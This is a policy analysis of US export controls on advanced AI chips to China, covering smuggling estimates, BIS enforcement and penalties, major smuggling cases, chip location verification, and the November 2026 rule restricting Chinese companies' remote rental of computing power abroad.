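Epoch AI used two methods to reach its median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents through 2025. The first starts with indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which allege that about 157,000 chips, equivalent to about 282,000 H100s, were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI discounts that number because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have reached China. It then scales the result up for undiscovered cases, assuming that about 25 percent of diverted computing power is discovered, and gets a median of 530,000.

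The second method starts from the sellers in China's gray market. Epoch AI multiplies the likely number of sellers by the likely volume each one handles, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, which gives 700,000. The combined median is higher than one might expect from the two estimates because both have long upper tails, which pull the average up.

| Estimate | Period | Median, in H100 equivalents | 90% range |
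|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 312,000 | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The oldest of these estimates comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), which found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stock figures implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable.

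Epoch AI's estimate is the best available, but two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up almost 90 percent of the computing power in the allegations it uses, and no court has ruled on either. The 25 percent detection rate is largely a guess, informed by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible, and that uncertainty accounts for much of the range in its results. The two estimation methods roughly agree, which is reassuring, although both probably include some of the same chips and news stories.

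Customs records are also consistent with large-scale smuggling, though they do not prove it. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100 equivalents. Gaps like this can have innocent causes, such as goods passing through a third country.

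C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found much smaller quantities in documents that name the chips. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, and most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. Fifty-six chips would fill only seven servers, but a few servers can run a capable model.

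Reuters reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, a leading AI developer, had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, according to FDD Action's *Support Export Control Legislation at HFAC Markup (April 22)* (2026).

### Screening by exporters

Sellers are the first to check buyers, and they know their customers better than BIS does, but they also profit from the sales. Chip designers often sell through distributors and server makers, so they may know little about who ends up with their chips.

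BIS has started to examine sales made through intermediaries. When it investigated the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, it asked Nvidia for records of both direct and indirect sales, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). The article predicts that suppliers will respond by demanding more documents from resellers about their customers.

A supplier can also act much faster than the government. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, 17 months before BIS put the company on the Entity List. But a supplier's list binds only that supplier, and Nvidia had already sold Megaspeed many chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly asked whether Nvidia had known its client, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

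Exporters need clear instructions to screen buyers well, but the government has been giving them less help. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* notes that official training and outreach have slowed while penalties have risen. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* found no money for better guidance in BIS's latest budget request. The lack of guidance probably hurts small distributors more than Nvidia, which can hire its own experts, and small distributors are the easiest sellers for smugglers to fool.

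### End-use checks and investigations

After a sale, US officials can visit the buyer to check that the goods are where they should be. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 of these checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, covering every kind of controlled product. Officers stationed at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88 percent of them, according to the bureau's *Annual Report to Congress*. BIS had 11 such officers in July 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025). That is an average of nearly 150 checks per officer a year.

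More checks would help only if officers visited the right buyers. The Commerce Department's inspector general audited BIS's efforts to detect illegal exports to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023 (Commerce OIG 2026). It found weaknesses in how BIS chose high-risk shipments to check, recorded the results and followed up on possible violations. BIS accepted four of the six recommendations. The audit is relevant to chip controls because BIS also checks chip buyers, but it did not cover AI chips, and BIS may have improved since.

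Inspectors also see only what is there on the day they visit. Prosecutors say one defendant in a $160 million smuggling case helped stage sham inspections to mislead US authorities. More officers would help little in China, where BIS has never had reliable access. They would be most useful in Southeast Asia, where governments are more willing to cooperate. Singaporean police joined BIS agents on a visit to Megaspeed, and in June 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 72 AI servers worth $13 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to the OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026).

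BIS has few people to follow up on what the checks find. Its agents averaged 26 open cases and 19 leads each, according to the *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). BIS had a reason to stress the burden because it was asking for money, but the delays in the Megaspeed case suggest that the problem is real.

### Money and staff

The administration has asked Congress for a large increase in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) budget for fiscal year 2027. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler 2026) gives the figures for enforcement, and Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* gives those for the whole bureau.

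| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole BIS budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officers overseas | 25 | 65 |

The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill would give BIS $414.2 million, according to the committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. This would cover more than 80 percent of the requested increase. At their 2025 pace, 65 overseas officers could carry out more than 9,000 checks a year.

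Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", but the request would make it about two and a half times as large. Even $301 million is small compared with the trade the unit would police. A single company, Megaspeed, reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware.

BIS says that enforcement pays for itself. Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, told Congress that the enforcement unit received $87 million in fiscal 2025 and brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution, a return of about three to one. But a third of that money came from one large case, so the return on another hundred agents might be much lower. Fines are also a poor measure of success, because full compliance would produce none.

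Several bills would give BIS more staff or expertise. The BIS STRENGTH Act would let the bureau hire semiconductor engineers, AI researchers and other specialists outside the normal civil service rules and at competitive pay. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *BIS STRENGTH Act* (2026). The hiring authority would be particularly useful if Congress told BIS to set technical standards for chip tracking, because the bureau would need people who could tell a secure design from a weak one.

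The Export Controls Enforcement Act would require at least 20 officers overseas, nearly double the number in place when its sponsors proposed it. BIS now has funding for 25, but the bill would still stop a future administration from cutting the number below 20. The BIS IT Modernization Act would improve the bureau's data systems so that it could spot shell companies and suspicious trade more easily. This would address the inspector general's complaint about how BIS chooses its targets.

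### Penalties

BIS cites the rise in civil and criminal penalties, from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, as evidence of stronger enforcement. But a few cases account for most of the increase. Cadence Design Systems, a maker of chip design software, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties in 2025. The remaining civil penalties totaled about $13 million, compared with $10 million for all of 2024. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines, accounted for $252 million of the roughly $258 million that BIS imposed in the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026.

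Cadence sold design software and hardware to Chinese organizations on the Entity List. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls, and its combined criminal and civil penalties came to more than $140 million. Applied Materials settled a civil case over machines it had exported to a listed company. Neither case involved AI chips. The penalties should worry other large companies with assets in the United States, but it is less clear that they worry smugglers.

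The law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Peters called this too low to deter violations. A simple calculation shows when he is right:

expected fine = probability of detection × fine

Suppose a smuggler buys $10 million of chips and resells them in China for $20 million, a markup at the upper end of the range Epoch AI gives. The profit is $10 million before expenses. If BIS bases the fine on the purchase price, the maximum is $20 million. With a 25 percent chance of detection, the expected fine is $5 million, half the profit. If the chips resell for $15 million, the profit is also $5 million and the smuggler roughly breaks even.

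A bill from Representative Keith Self would double the maximum fine to four times the value of the transaction and raise the alternative limit to $1.2 million, according to his office's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control* (2025). The table shows how likely detection would have to be for the expected fine to equal the profit from a violation.

| Resale price of $10 million of chips | Profit | Detection needed under current law | Detection needed under the bill |
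|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million | $5 million | 25% | 12.5% |
| $20 million | $10 million | 50% | 25% |
| $30 million | $20 million | 100% | 50% |

The last row may be closest to conditions in late 2026, when sellers in China were asking three times as much for an H200 server as a year earlier. At that markup, even the higher fine would not be enough unless BIS caught half of all shipments.

The calculation overstates the expected fine because Epoch AI's 25 percent is only the share of diverted computing power that investigators or journalists discover. BIS must then prove the case, impose the maximum fine and collect the money, and a foreign shell company with no assets will never pay. But the calculation also leaves out prison and the loss of the chips. Defendants in the largest chip case face up to 20 years in prison, which is likely to deter an American executive far more than a fine on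 the company. The threat of prison will do much less to deter a broker who never enters a country that would extradite him.

Doubling the fine raises the expected fine as much as doubling the detection rate does. Raising the fine costs the government almost nothing, but it works only against people who can pay. Better detection also works against those who can't, because officials can seize the chips and cut off the buyer.

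Paying informants is an inexpensive way to improve detection. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected when their information leads to penalties above $1 million, according to FDD Action, which supports the bill. For a $20 million fine, the reward would be $2 million to $6 million. A large scheme involves warehouse staff, accountants and shippers, any of whom might come forward for that much money. But informants would receive nothing if the fine could not be collected, so the program would work best on employees of established companies.

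Another bill would extend the time limit for bringing cases from five years to ten. Mondaq reports that Peters backed the change. A longer limit would help with schemes that are discovered only when a participant talks, though a penalty imposed nine years later would come too late to affect who has the chips.

### The chip smuggling cases

By November 2026 the Justice Department had charged 17 defendants in six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. On December 8, 2025, it announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. The Texas company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty. Prosecutors charged two other businessmen with conspiracy, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025).

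The $160 million is much more than the value of the chips that reached China. Based on the plea agreement, Epoch AI counts 1,776 of them, which would be worth about $53 million at $30,000 each. The announcement came on the same day as President Trump's decision to allow H200 sales. Licensed sales could reduce smuggling by giving buyers a lawful alternative, but only if Beijing let the chips in.

The largest case began in March 2026, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a US server maker, and two other people connected to the company with conspiring to divert $2.5 billion of servers to China. The indictment did not name the company, according to FDD (2026), and the charges remain allegations. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China, although prosecutors appear to believe that at least half of the $2.5 billion ended up there.

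| Case | Amount at issue | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global network | At least $160 million of chips | Company and owner pleaded guilty; two others charged |
| Super Micro employees | $2.5 billion of servers | Three people charged |
| Megaspeed | $4.6 billion of imports, with an unknown share allegedly diverted | No charges announced; on the Entity List since November 2026 |
| Cadence | Over $140 million in combined penalties | Guilty plea and civil settlement |
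| Applied Materials | $252 million penalty | Civil settlement |

These cases show that investigators can find big schemes, but they also suggest that the process is slow. Some of the Super Micro shipments took place in April and May 2025, and the charges came almost a year later. The chips were probably running in Chinese data centers well before the charges.

### Megaspeed and the Entity List

Megaspeed bought Nvidia chips for data centers in Southeast Asia. According to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI, it imported at least 136,000, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining chips, roughly 50,000, could have been diverted, or some could have been in storage or at other sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls.

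The Commerce and Justice departments published a rare account of the investigation in mid-November 2026. Commerce opened it in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and inspected Megaspeed's premises the following month. Justice then took the lead in a criminal investigation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a less flattering account from the New York Times, which reported that Commerce agents worked on the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the department handed it over in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

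A transfer to the Justice Department is normal if investigators suspect a crime, because only prosecutors can bring criminal charges. But the transfer doesn't explain why BIS waited so long to restrict Megaspeed's purchases, since officials can list a company on much weaker evidence than a conviction requires. A listing can alert a suspect, which is sometimes a reason to wait, but Megaspeed had known about the investigation since the June 2025 visit.

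BIS listed Megaspeed on November 23, 2026, along with six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The six include a Singapore unit of Alibaba, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. BIS cited a significant risk that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Alibaba denied ever diverting restricted chips.

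These were the first additions to the list since October 2025. The Korea Times also reports that the United States has held off listing DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT. A bill from Representative Ann Wagner would require the responsible committee to vote within 30 days on any proposal to list a company. Under that deadline, the committee would have had to decide on Megaspeed, though officials who wanted to avoid a dispute with Beijing could still have voted no.

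Even the listing's effect is disputed. McGuire points out that BIS left out the footnote it normally uses to extend a listing to chips made abroad, as nearly all of Nvidia's are. BIS replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed without a license is now illegal, wherever the chip was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS seems right about the best chips, because a separate foreign direct product rule already covers them worldwide. But the omission may matter for weaker chips outside that rule, as Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains.

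### What a delay measurement can prove

Location verification could tell officials much sooner that chips were missing. The simplest method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. The manufacturer stores a secret digital key in each chip. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with the key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered. The server also times the exchange, which sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

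maximum distance = round-trip time × speed of light ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a signal to a chip that should be across the border in Johor, Malaysia, and receives a reply in 5 milliseconds. That time covers the trip in both directions, so the chip can be no more than 750 kilometers away. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The chip is therefore not in Hainan or anywhere in mainland China.

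A fast answer proves that a chip is nearby. Software can only add delay, so a smuggler cannot make a distant chip look close by relaying messages through another computer. A slow answer proves very little, because a chip that takes 40 milliseconds to respond could be in Beijing or in Johor behind a slow network.

Verifying a chip's location by its response time is harder near China's borders. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometers from China, so a server there would need an answer within about one millisecond, including the time the chip takes to sign it, to confirm that the chip is not in China. Officials would need several servers in well-chosen places, and they might still be unable to rule out that a chip had been moved a short distance across the border.

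Verification can also fail if somebody extracts a chip's secret key, because another device could then respond in its place. The key therefore has to be very hard to copy. A chip that never responds may be in China, but it may also be broken or in a data center that blocks outside connections. The test also does not show who is using a chip, so a chip verified to be in Johor may be working for a customer in Shanghai.

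Even so, the method would help officials choose where to send inspectors. If 200 of a data center's 10,000 chips stopped responding, an inspector could ask to see those 200, and smugglers would need a convincing explanation ready for every missing chip.

### The Chip Security Act and Fleet Intelligence

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking. The Commerce Department would have to establish security mechanisms for advanced chips that go abroad, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The committee approved the bill in March 2026, and its chair, Brian Mast, said exporters needed confidence that the chips would not reach China's military. The version heading into the defense bill would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, according to Eastland.

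How much the law achieved would depend on the standard the Commerce Department wrote. A cryptographic test like the one above would be hard to fool, but inventory monitoring could consist of little more than a customer's own list of serial numbers and an occasional visit to check it.

Without waiting for Congress to require it, Nvidia said on November 30, 2026, that neoclouds outside the United States (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets Nvidia confirm the identity and location of chips during BIS inspections, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery.

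This would have applied to a company like Megaspeed, so it addresses a real gap. But Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips so far, less than 2 percent of the number Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. The requirement applies only to neoclouds, and Nvidia has not said what happens to a customer that refuses. Nvidia could also weaken the policy later if no law required it, and it would be checking customers whose orders it wants to keep.

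### Industry's objections

An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that chip tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. Nvidia's own requirement undercuts that argument for tracking in general, but tracking that resists tampering may still be hard to achieve. Software that honest customers install voluntarily is much easier to build than a mechanism that can withstand a determined smuggler with the chip in a laboratory. Congress could therefore accept software on current chips and require stronger protection only in future designs.

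Security is a more serious objection. Any feature that communicates with the outside gives attackers another possible way to attack the chip, and foreign customers may suspect that a chip that reports its location can do more than that. Chinese regulators have already raised such fears about the H20. However, a location test does not need to read a customer's data or be able to switch off a chip, so the standard could forbid both and let outside experts inspect the code. That should satisfy many companies in Malaysia or Singapore, though probably not the Chinese government.

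The cost depends mostly on timing. Running a network of servers should be cheap. If it cost $50 million a year, that would be less than $9 for each of the 5.9 million chips Nvidia is expected to make in 2026. A sudden requirement for new hardware could cost far more, because chips take years to design and Nvidia might have to hold back models that were ready to ship.

Stronger enforcement also costs US companies their sales of chips that are now smuggled. If Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling for 2025 is right, and the chips sold at the prices in the Super Micro case, those sales were worth about $8.5 billion. That is equal to 4 percent of Nvidia's revenue in its last fiscal year, though some of the money went to server makers. While chips remain scarce, Nvidia could sell most of those chips to other buyers.

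## Extending controls to rented computing power

A Chinese company can use advanced chips without smuggling them by renting them in Malaysia. The chips arrive lawfully, stay where the seller said they would go and pass any inspection, while engineers in Shanghai use them over a network. Before November 2026, better enforcement alone could not have stopped this, because the rules mainly governed where a chip went and who owned it, and lawyers disputed whether they also governed who used it.

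### The cost and scale of renting

Chinese companies began renting computing power soon after the first controls. CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls* cites a Financial Times report that iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that could no longer buy Nvidia's A100 chip, could still rent it through other companies. ChinaTalk's median estimate is that Chinese companies were renting 1.03 million H100 equivalents abroad by the end of 2025, which is more than Huawei's expected output for all of 2026.

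Renting chips is cheaper than smuggling them. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, renting an H200 around the clock would cost about $26,000 a year, including electricity, cooling and maintenance. In October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than $110,000 per chip for H200 servers. That would cover over four years of rent, and the buyer would still need to pay for a building and power. A company that rents can also switch to better chips when its contract ends.

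Renting 1.03 million H100 equivalents would cost about $27 billion a year at the same assumed price. The actual cost is probably lower, because newer chips usually provide more computing power per dollar. Even so, blocking these rentals would leave many customers looking for chips, and some would turn to smugglers. A rule against renting would therefore make enforcement against smuggling more important.

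### How far the earlier rules reached

According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014. It reasoned that the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology, only the results of the work the customer submits.

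The October 2023 rule on advanced chips required a license for chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau. The rule clearly covered a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary that bought chips for itself, but it was much less clear whether it covered a Malaysian company that bought the chips and rented them to Chinese customers.

According to Mondaq, BIS warned in May 2025 that supplying chips to a data center that would train AI models for Chinese companies was a red flag, because the models might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Exporters had to look into such sales, but BIS did not say that a license was required whenever a data center had Chinese customers.

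The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, issued May 31, 2026, stated that the license requirement for Chinese companies' own operations abroad had applied continuously since November 17, 2023. Exporters had been unsure about the requirement because the AI Diffusion Rule had folded it, for the most powerful chips, into a worldwide requirement that BIS then stopped enforcing. The guidance also told legitimate data center operators that, "until further notice", they did not have to stop using chips they already had. It did not mention customers who rent computing power.

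### Whether there was a gap

In November, BIS interpreted the 2023 wording more broadly. It wrote that "for an entity" had always covered chips bought on a Chinese company's behalf, including when that company was the main remote user, with more than 50 percent of a data center's computing power. According to Holland & Knight, BIS advised companies that had violated this requirement to report themselves. Under this interpretation, a data center that rented most of its chips to one Chinese company in 2024 may have received them illegally.

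National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calls this position retroactive, and Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about past data centers "contestable". Supporters of the new rule also imply that the earlier rules left a gap. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

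BIS's reading is reasonable for a data center built for one Chinese tenant, because it is natural to say that the chips there are for that tenant. It is less convincing as a guide to what companies should have known, since BIS's own published advice suggested the opposite. BIS does not claim that the old rule covered every remote customer with half or less of a data center's computing power, and the rule did leave a gap for many of those customers.

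### The 12 million threshold

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, applies to data centers anywhere outside the United States. A supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center gives, or will give, companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there also count. In practice, these are mostly Chinese companies.

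For H100s or H200s, the threshold works out as:

12,000,000 TPP ÷ 15,800 TPP per chip ≈ 760 chips

Newer chips reach the threshold in smaller numbers. National Law Review calculates that 334 Blackwell B200s would exceed it, as would four of Nvidia's 72-chip B300 racks.

The Bureau of Industry and Security wants to keep Chinese companies from training or running advanced models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks, espionage or disinformation. The threshold is strict for training. At 40 percent of top speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to do 10²⁶ operations, the amount of training computation the Diffusion Rule used to identify controlled models. But 760 H200s would fill 95 servers, each able to run a trillion-parameter model, and that is more than enough for a serious hacking operation.

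Nvidia's older test of who uses a data center would allow much of this. In November, Nvidia told operators that 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. An operator with 10,000 H100s could meet that requirement and still rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times the new threshold.

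### Two sites with 500 H100s each

The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as one system. Suppose an operator in Japan wants to buy 1,000 H100s, put 500 at each of two sites, and rent them to several Chinese companies. Each site would supply about 7.9 million TPP, so neither would reach the threshold alone.

| Use of the 1,000 H100s | TPP that counts | License needed under the new rule? |
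|---|---|---|
| Separate sites, all chips rented to Chinese companies | 7.9 million at each site | No |
| Linked sites, all chips rented to Chinese companies | 15.8 million | Yes |
| Linked sites, half the chips rented to Chinese companies | 7.9 million | No |
| Linked sites, all chips used only for exempt recommender systems | 15.8 million | No, if the exporter reports it to BIS |

BIS's reading of the 2023 rule complicates the first and third rows. Under that reading, if one Chinese company used more than half of a site's computing power, the supplier could need a license even if the site was below 12 million TPP.

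It is also hard to say exactly when sites are linked. A digital connection can be enough, and Morrison Foerster describes linked sites as ones that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. Many operators do some of this to keep their services running when a site fails. Two sites that move customers' jobs back and forth probably form a single system, but backing up each other's files is probably not enough. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment on the threshold and the method for adding up computing power. BIS will take comments until January 19, 2027.

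Operators can respond by separating their sites. Twenty unconnected data centers could each rent 750 H100s to Chinese customers, 15,000 in total, without any reaching the threshold. Those chips would be much less useful for a single large training run, which needs fast connections between chips, but customers could still use them to answer users' questions or run thousands of small experiments. The rule is therefore better at stopping large training runs than at limiting the total computing power Chinese companies rent.

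Data centers inside the United States are exempt because chips installed there have never left the country. National Law Review concludes that the rule does not cover computing power rented from them, so a Chinese company can use their chips without a license under this rule. However, the US government can inspect these data centers far more easily than ones in Johor.

### Changes of use and the 90-day deadline

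The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. Suppose a Thai operator bought 2,000 H100s for a local bank, and the bank leaves. If the operator then rents the chips to a Chinese company, it needs a license even though the chips haven't moved, because BIS treats the new use as a transfer within the country. WilmerHale notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and that US companies get no exception for the data centers they run abroad.

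Operators that were already supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, to continue. BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025. At that pace, an operator would have to apply by December 17, 2026, a month before the comment period closes, to have an answer in time.

Operators that miss the deadline face a vague threat of "future export restrictions". Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says the consequences are unclear for operators that apply on time but do not receive a license by the deadline. WilmerHale adds that BIS has not identified which existing prohibition these licenses would lift. Still, the prospect of losing access to new US chips should worry any operator that plans to continue in business, regardless of its legal position on the chips it already has.

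### The exception for recommender systems

Online shops and social media companies use AI to choose which products or videos to show each user. The rule exempts computing power for these commercial recommender systems because BIS does not consider them the same threat to national security. To qualify, a system must be designed and used only to rank, filter or suggest content or products. WilmerHale notes that the exemption does not cover any system that generates new content.

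The distinction is hard to enforce because the same chips can do both jobs. An operator could rent 5,000 H100s to a Chinese video company to run its recommendation system, and the company could use them at night to train a chatbot. That would break the rule, but BIS would have trouble detecting it without records of what the chips were doing.

Honest use of the exception also helps Chinese AI developers. A company that runs its recommendation systems on rented chips abroad can use its chips in China for training. If 5,000 rented H100s take over work that 5,000 chips in China were doing, the company gains as much computing power for AI as if it had rented the H100s for AI. The gain could be smaller in practice because moving the work may be slow or conflict with Chinese data rules.

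### Southeast Asia, Brazil and the Emirates

Under a separate requirement, exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if the data center receiving them has no Chinese customers. BIS justifies the requirement by the risk of diversion. It reviews applications case by case, considering US national security and foreign policy, how well the country controls its own exports, and whether it cooperates with BIS on enforcement, according to National Law Review.

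Buyers headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt from this requirement if the supplier files monthly reports naming the parties, the chips and their destination. A Malaysian cloud company has to wait for a license to buy 100 H100s, while Microsoft does not have to wait for one to supply its data center in the same country. This gives US cloud companies an advantage over local rivals. It is reasonable to assume that US companies are safer on average, but prosecutors in the largest chip smuggling case have charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a US company.

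The United Arab Emirates has easier terms, with a presumption of approval and a list of buyers who need no license. Holland & Knight describes the Emirati license requirement as new, while Legal 500 says the rule preserves the terms BIS set in July. According to Legal 500, the data center rule still applies to buyers on the approved list, so an approved buyer such as G42 would need a license if it gave Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP.

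The Commerce Department can add more countries to the list of five. It also threatens import restrictions and a lower status under US export rules for governments that tolerate evasion. This gives Malaysia a reason to police its data centers, but also gives countries with no diversion problem reason to worry about depending on US chips.

### What case-by-case review leaves open

BIS will review applications under the data center rule case by case, and it has not said which factors it will consider, according to Legal 500. The rule could therefore end most large-scale renting to Chinese companies or just add paperwork.

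If BIS refused every application and nobody evaded the rule, Chinese companies could lose much of the 1.03 million H100 equivalents they rent, over a third of ChinaTalk's estimate of their total computing power. They would keep what they use for recommender systems and what they rent in amounts below the threshold. If BIS approved every application, they would lose almost nothing, but the US government would learn who was renting the chips.

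The default also treats renting more leniently than buying in some cases. Suppose ByteDance wants 1,000 Blackwell B200s. If it bought them for a data center in Shanghai, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would presume denial, and BIS kept the same presumption for Chinese companies' own operations abroad. If a Malaysian company bought the chips and rented them to ByteDance, the new rule would call for case-by-case review. BIS could still presume denial if ByteDance used more than half of the data center, but it has not explained how the old and new rules interact.

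There is little evidence yet of how BIS will decide. On the day the Commerce Department announced the rule, President Trump said that selling chips below the most advanced level was good, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. BIS will also carry out a rule that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote. The first few large decisions will probably reveal more about the policy than the rule's text.

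### The burden on operators and lost business

A chip supplier has to know who its customer's customers are and who owns them to avoid accidentally breaking the rule. BIS wants these checks because Chinese companies could otherwise hide behind spinoffs and restructured subsidiaries. Holland & Knight notes that the checks must also cover non-Chinese customers that train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one. A company that supplies chips to a data center could therefore need to check whether a Singaporean startup using that data center sells its chatbot to a Chinese airline.

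Large cloud companies already have compliance staff and can probably comply with the rule. A small operator may know little about a customer beyond its name and credit card, and the customer may refuse to reveal its investors or clients. The cheapest way to comply would be to turn away anyone with a link to China, even though the rule allows small amounts of access and BIS might license larger ones.

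Industry also worries about losing business to suppliers that do not use US technology. For now, few such suppliers can offer comparable chips. The foreign direct product rule covers nearly every advanced chip made in Taiwan, whoever designed it. Huawei cannot make enough chips for its customers in China, and BIS has warned, according to Mondaq, that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere "risks violating" US rules. The risk of losing business will grow if Huawei's output rises quickly, because data centers in Malaysia that have lost their Chinese tenants would be obvious customers.

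In the meantime, the loss should fall mainly on operators rather than Nvidia, which told investors that other buyers would take its chips. An operator with 1,000 H100s rented to Chinese companies at $3 an hour each would lose about $2.2 million for every month they stood idle. It should find new tenants quickly while chips are scarce, but perhaps not at the same price.

### The Remote Access Security Act

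On January 12, 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clearer authority over rented computing power. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' access, over the internet or through cloud services, to items covered by the EAR. Those items include chips in the United States, so the bill could also cover the domestic data centers that the November rule leaves out.

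Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons sponsor the Senate version, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate has not passed it. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

BIS supported the bill, then issued its rule without the bill having passed. An opponent in court would cite that history and the 2009 advice to argue that BIS itself had thought it lacked the power. Since 2024, judges have not had to defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law. BIS's best answer is that it is regulating chips, not cloud services. ECRA lets it control transfers within a foreign country, and the EAR already defines a transfer to include a change in who uses an item or what they use it for.

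That argument is strongest for new shipments. BIS has long required licenses for goods based on what the buyer plans to do with them, and serving Chinese customers from a data center is one such use. The argument is weaker for chips that a foreign company bought lawfully years ago and now rents to a new customer, because the customer receives only computing time. It is weakest for penalties over past rentals, because a company could say it followed BIS's published advice.

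A new law would remove much of the legal doubt about future rentals, but it probably would not settle the dispute over past ones. Without such a law, operators might ignore the parts of the rule they expected a court to strike down. That would still be risky, because BIS could refuse them the next generation of chips even if it could not control how they used the chips they already had.

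## What each option lets the government and Congress see and stop

The Commerce Department can approve or refuse an advanced chip export without consulting Congress, as The Standard notes. Much of the argument in Washington since the H200 decision has been about whether the department should keep that freedom.

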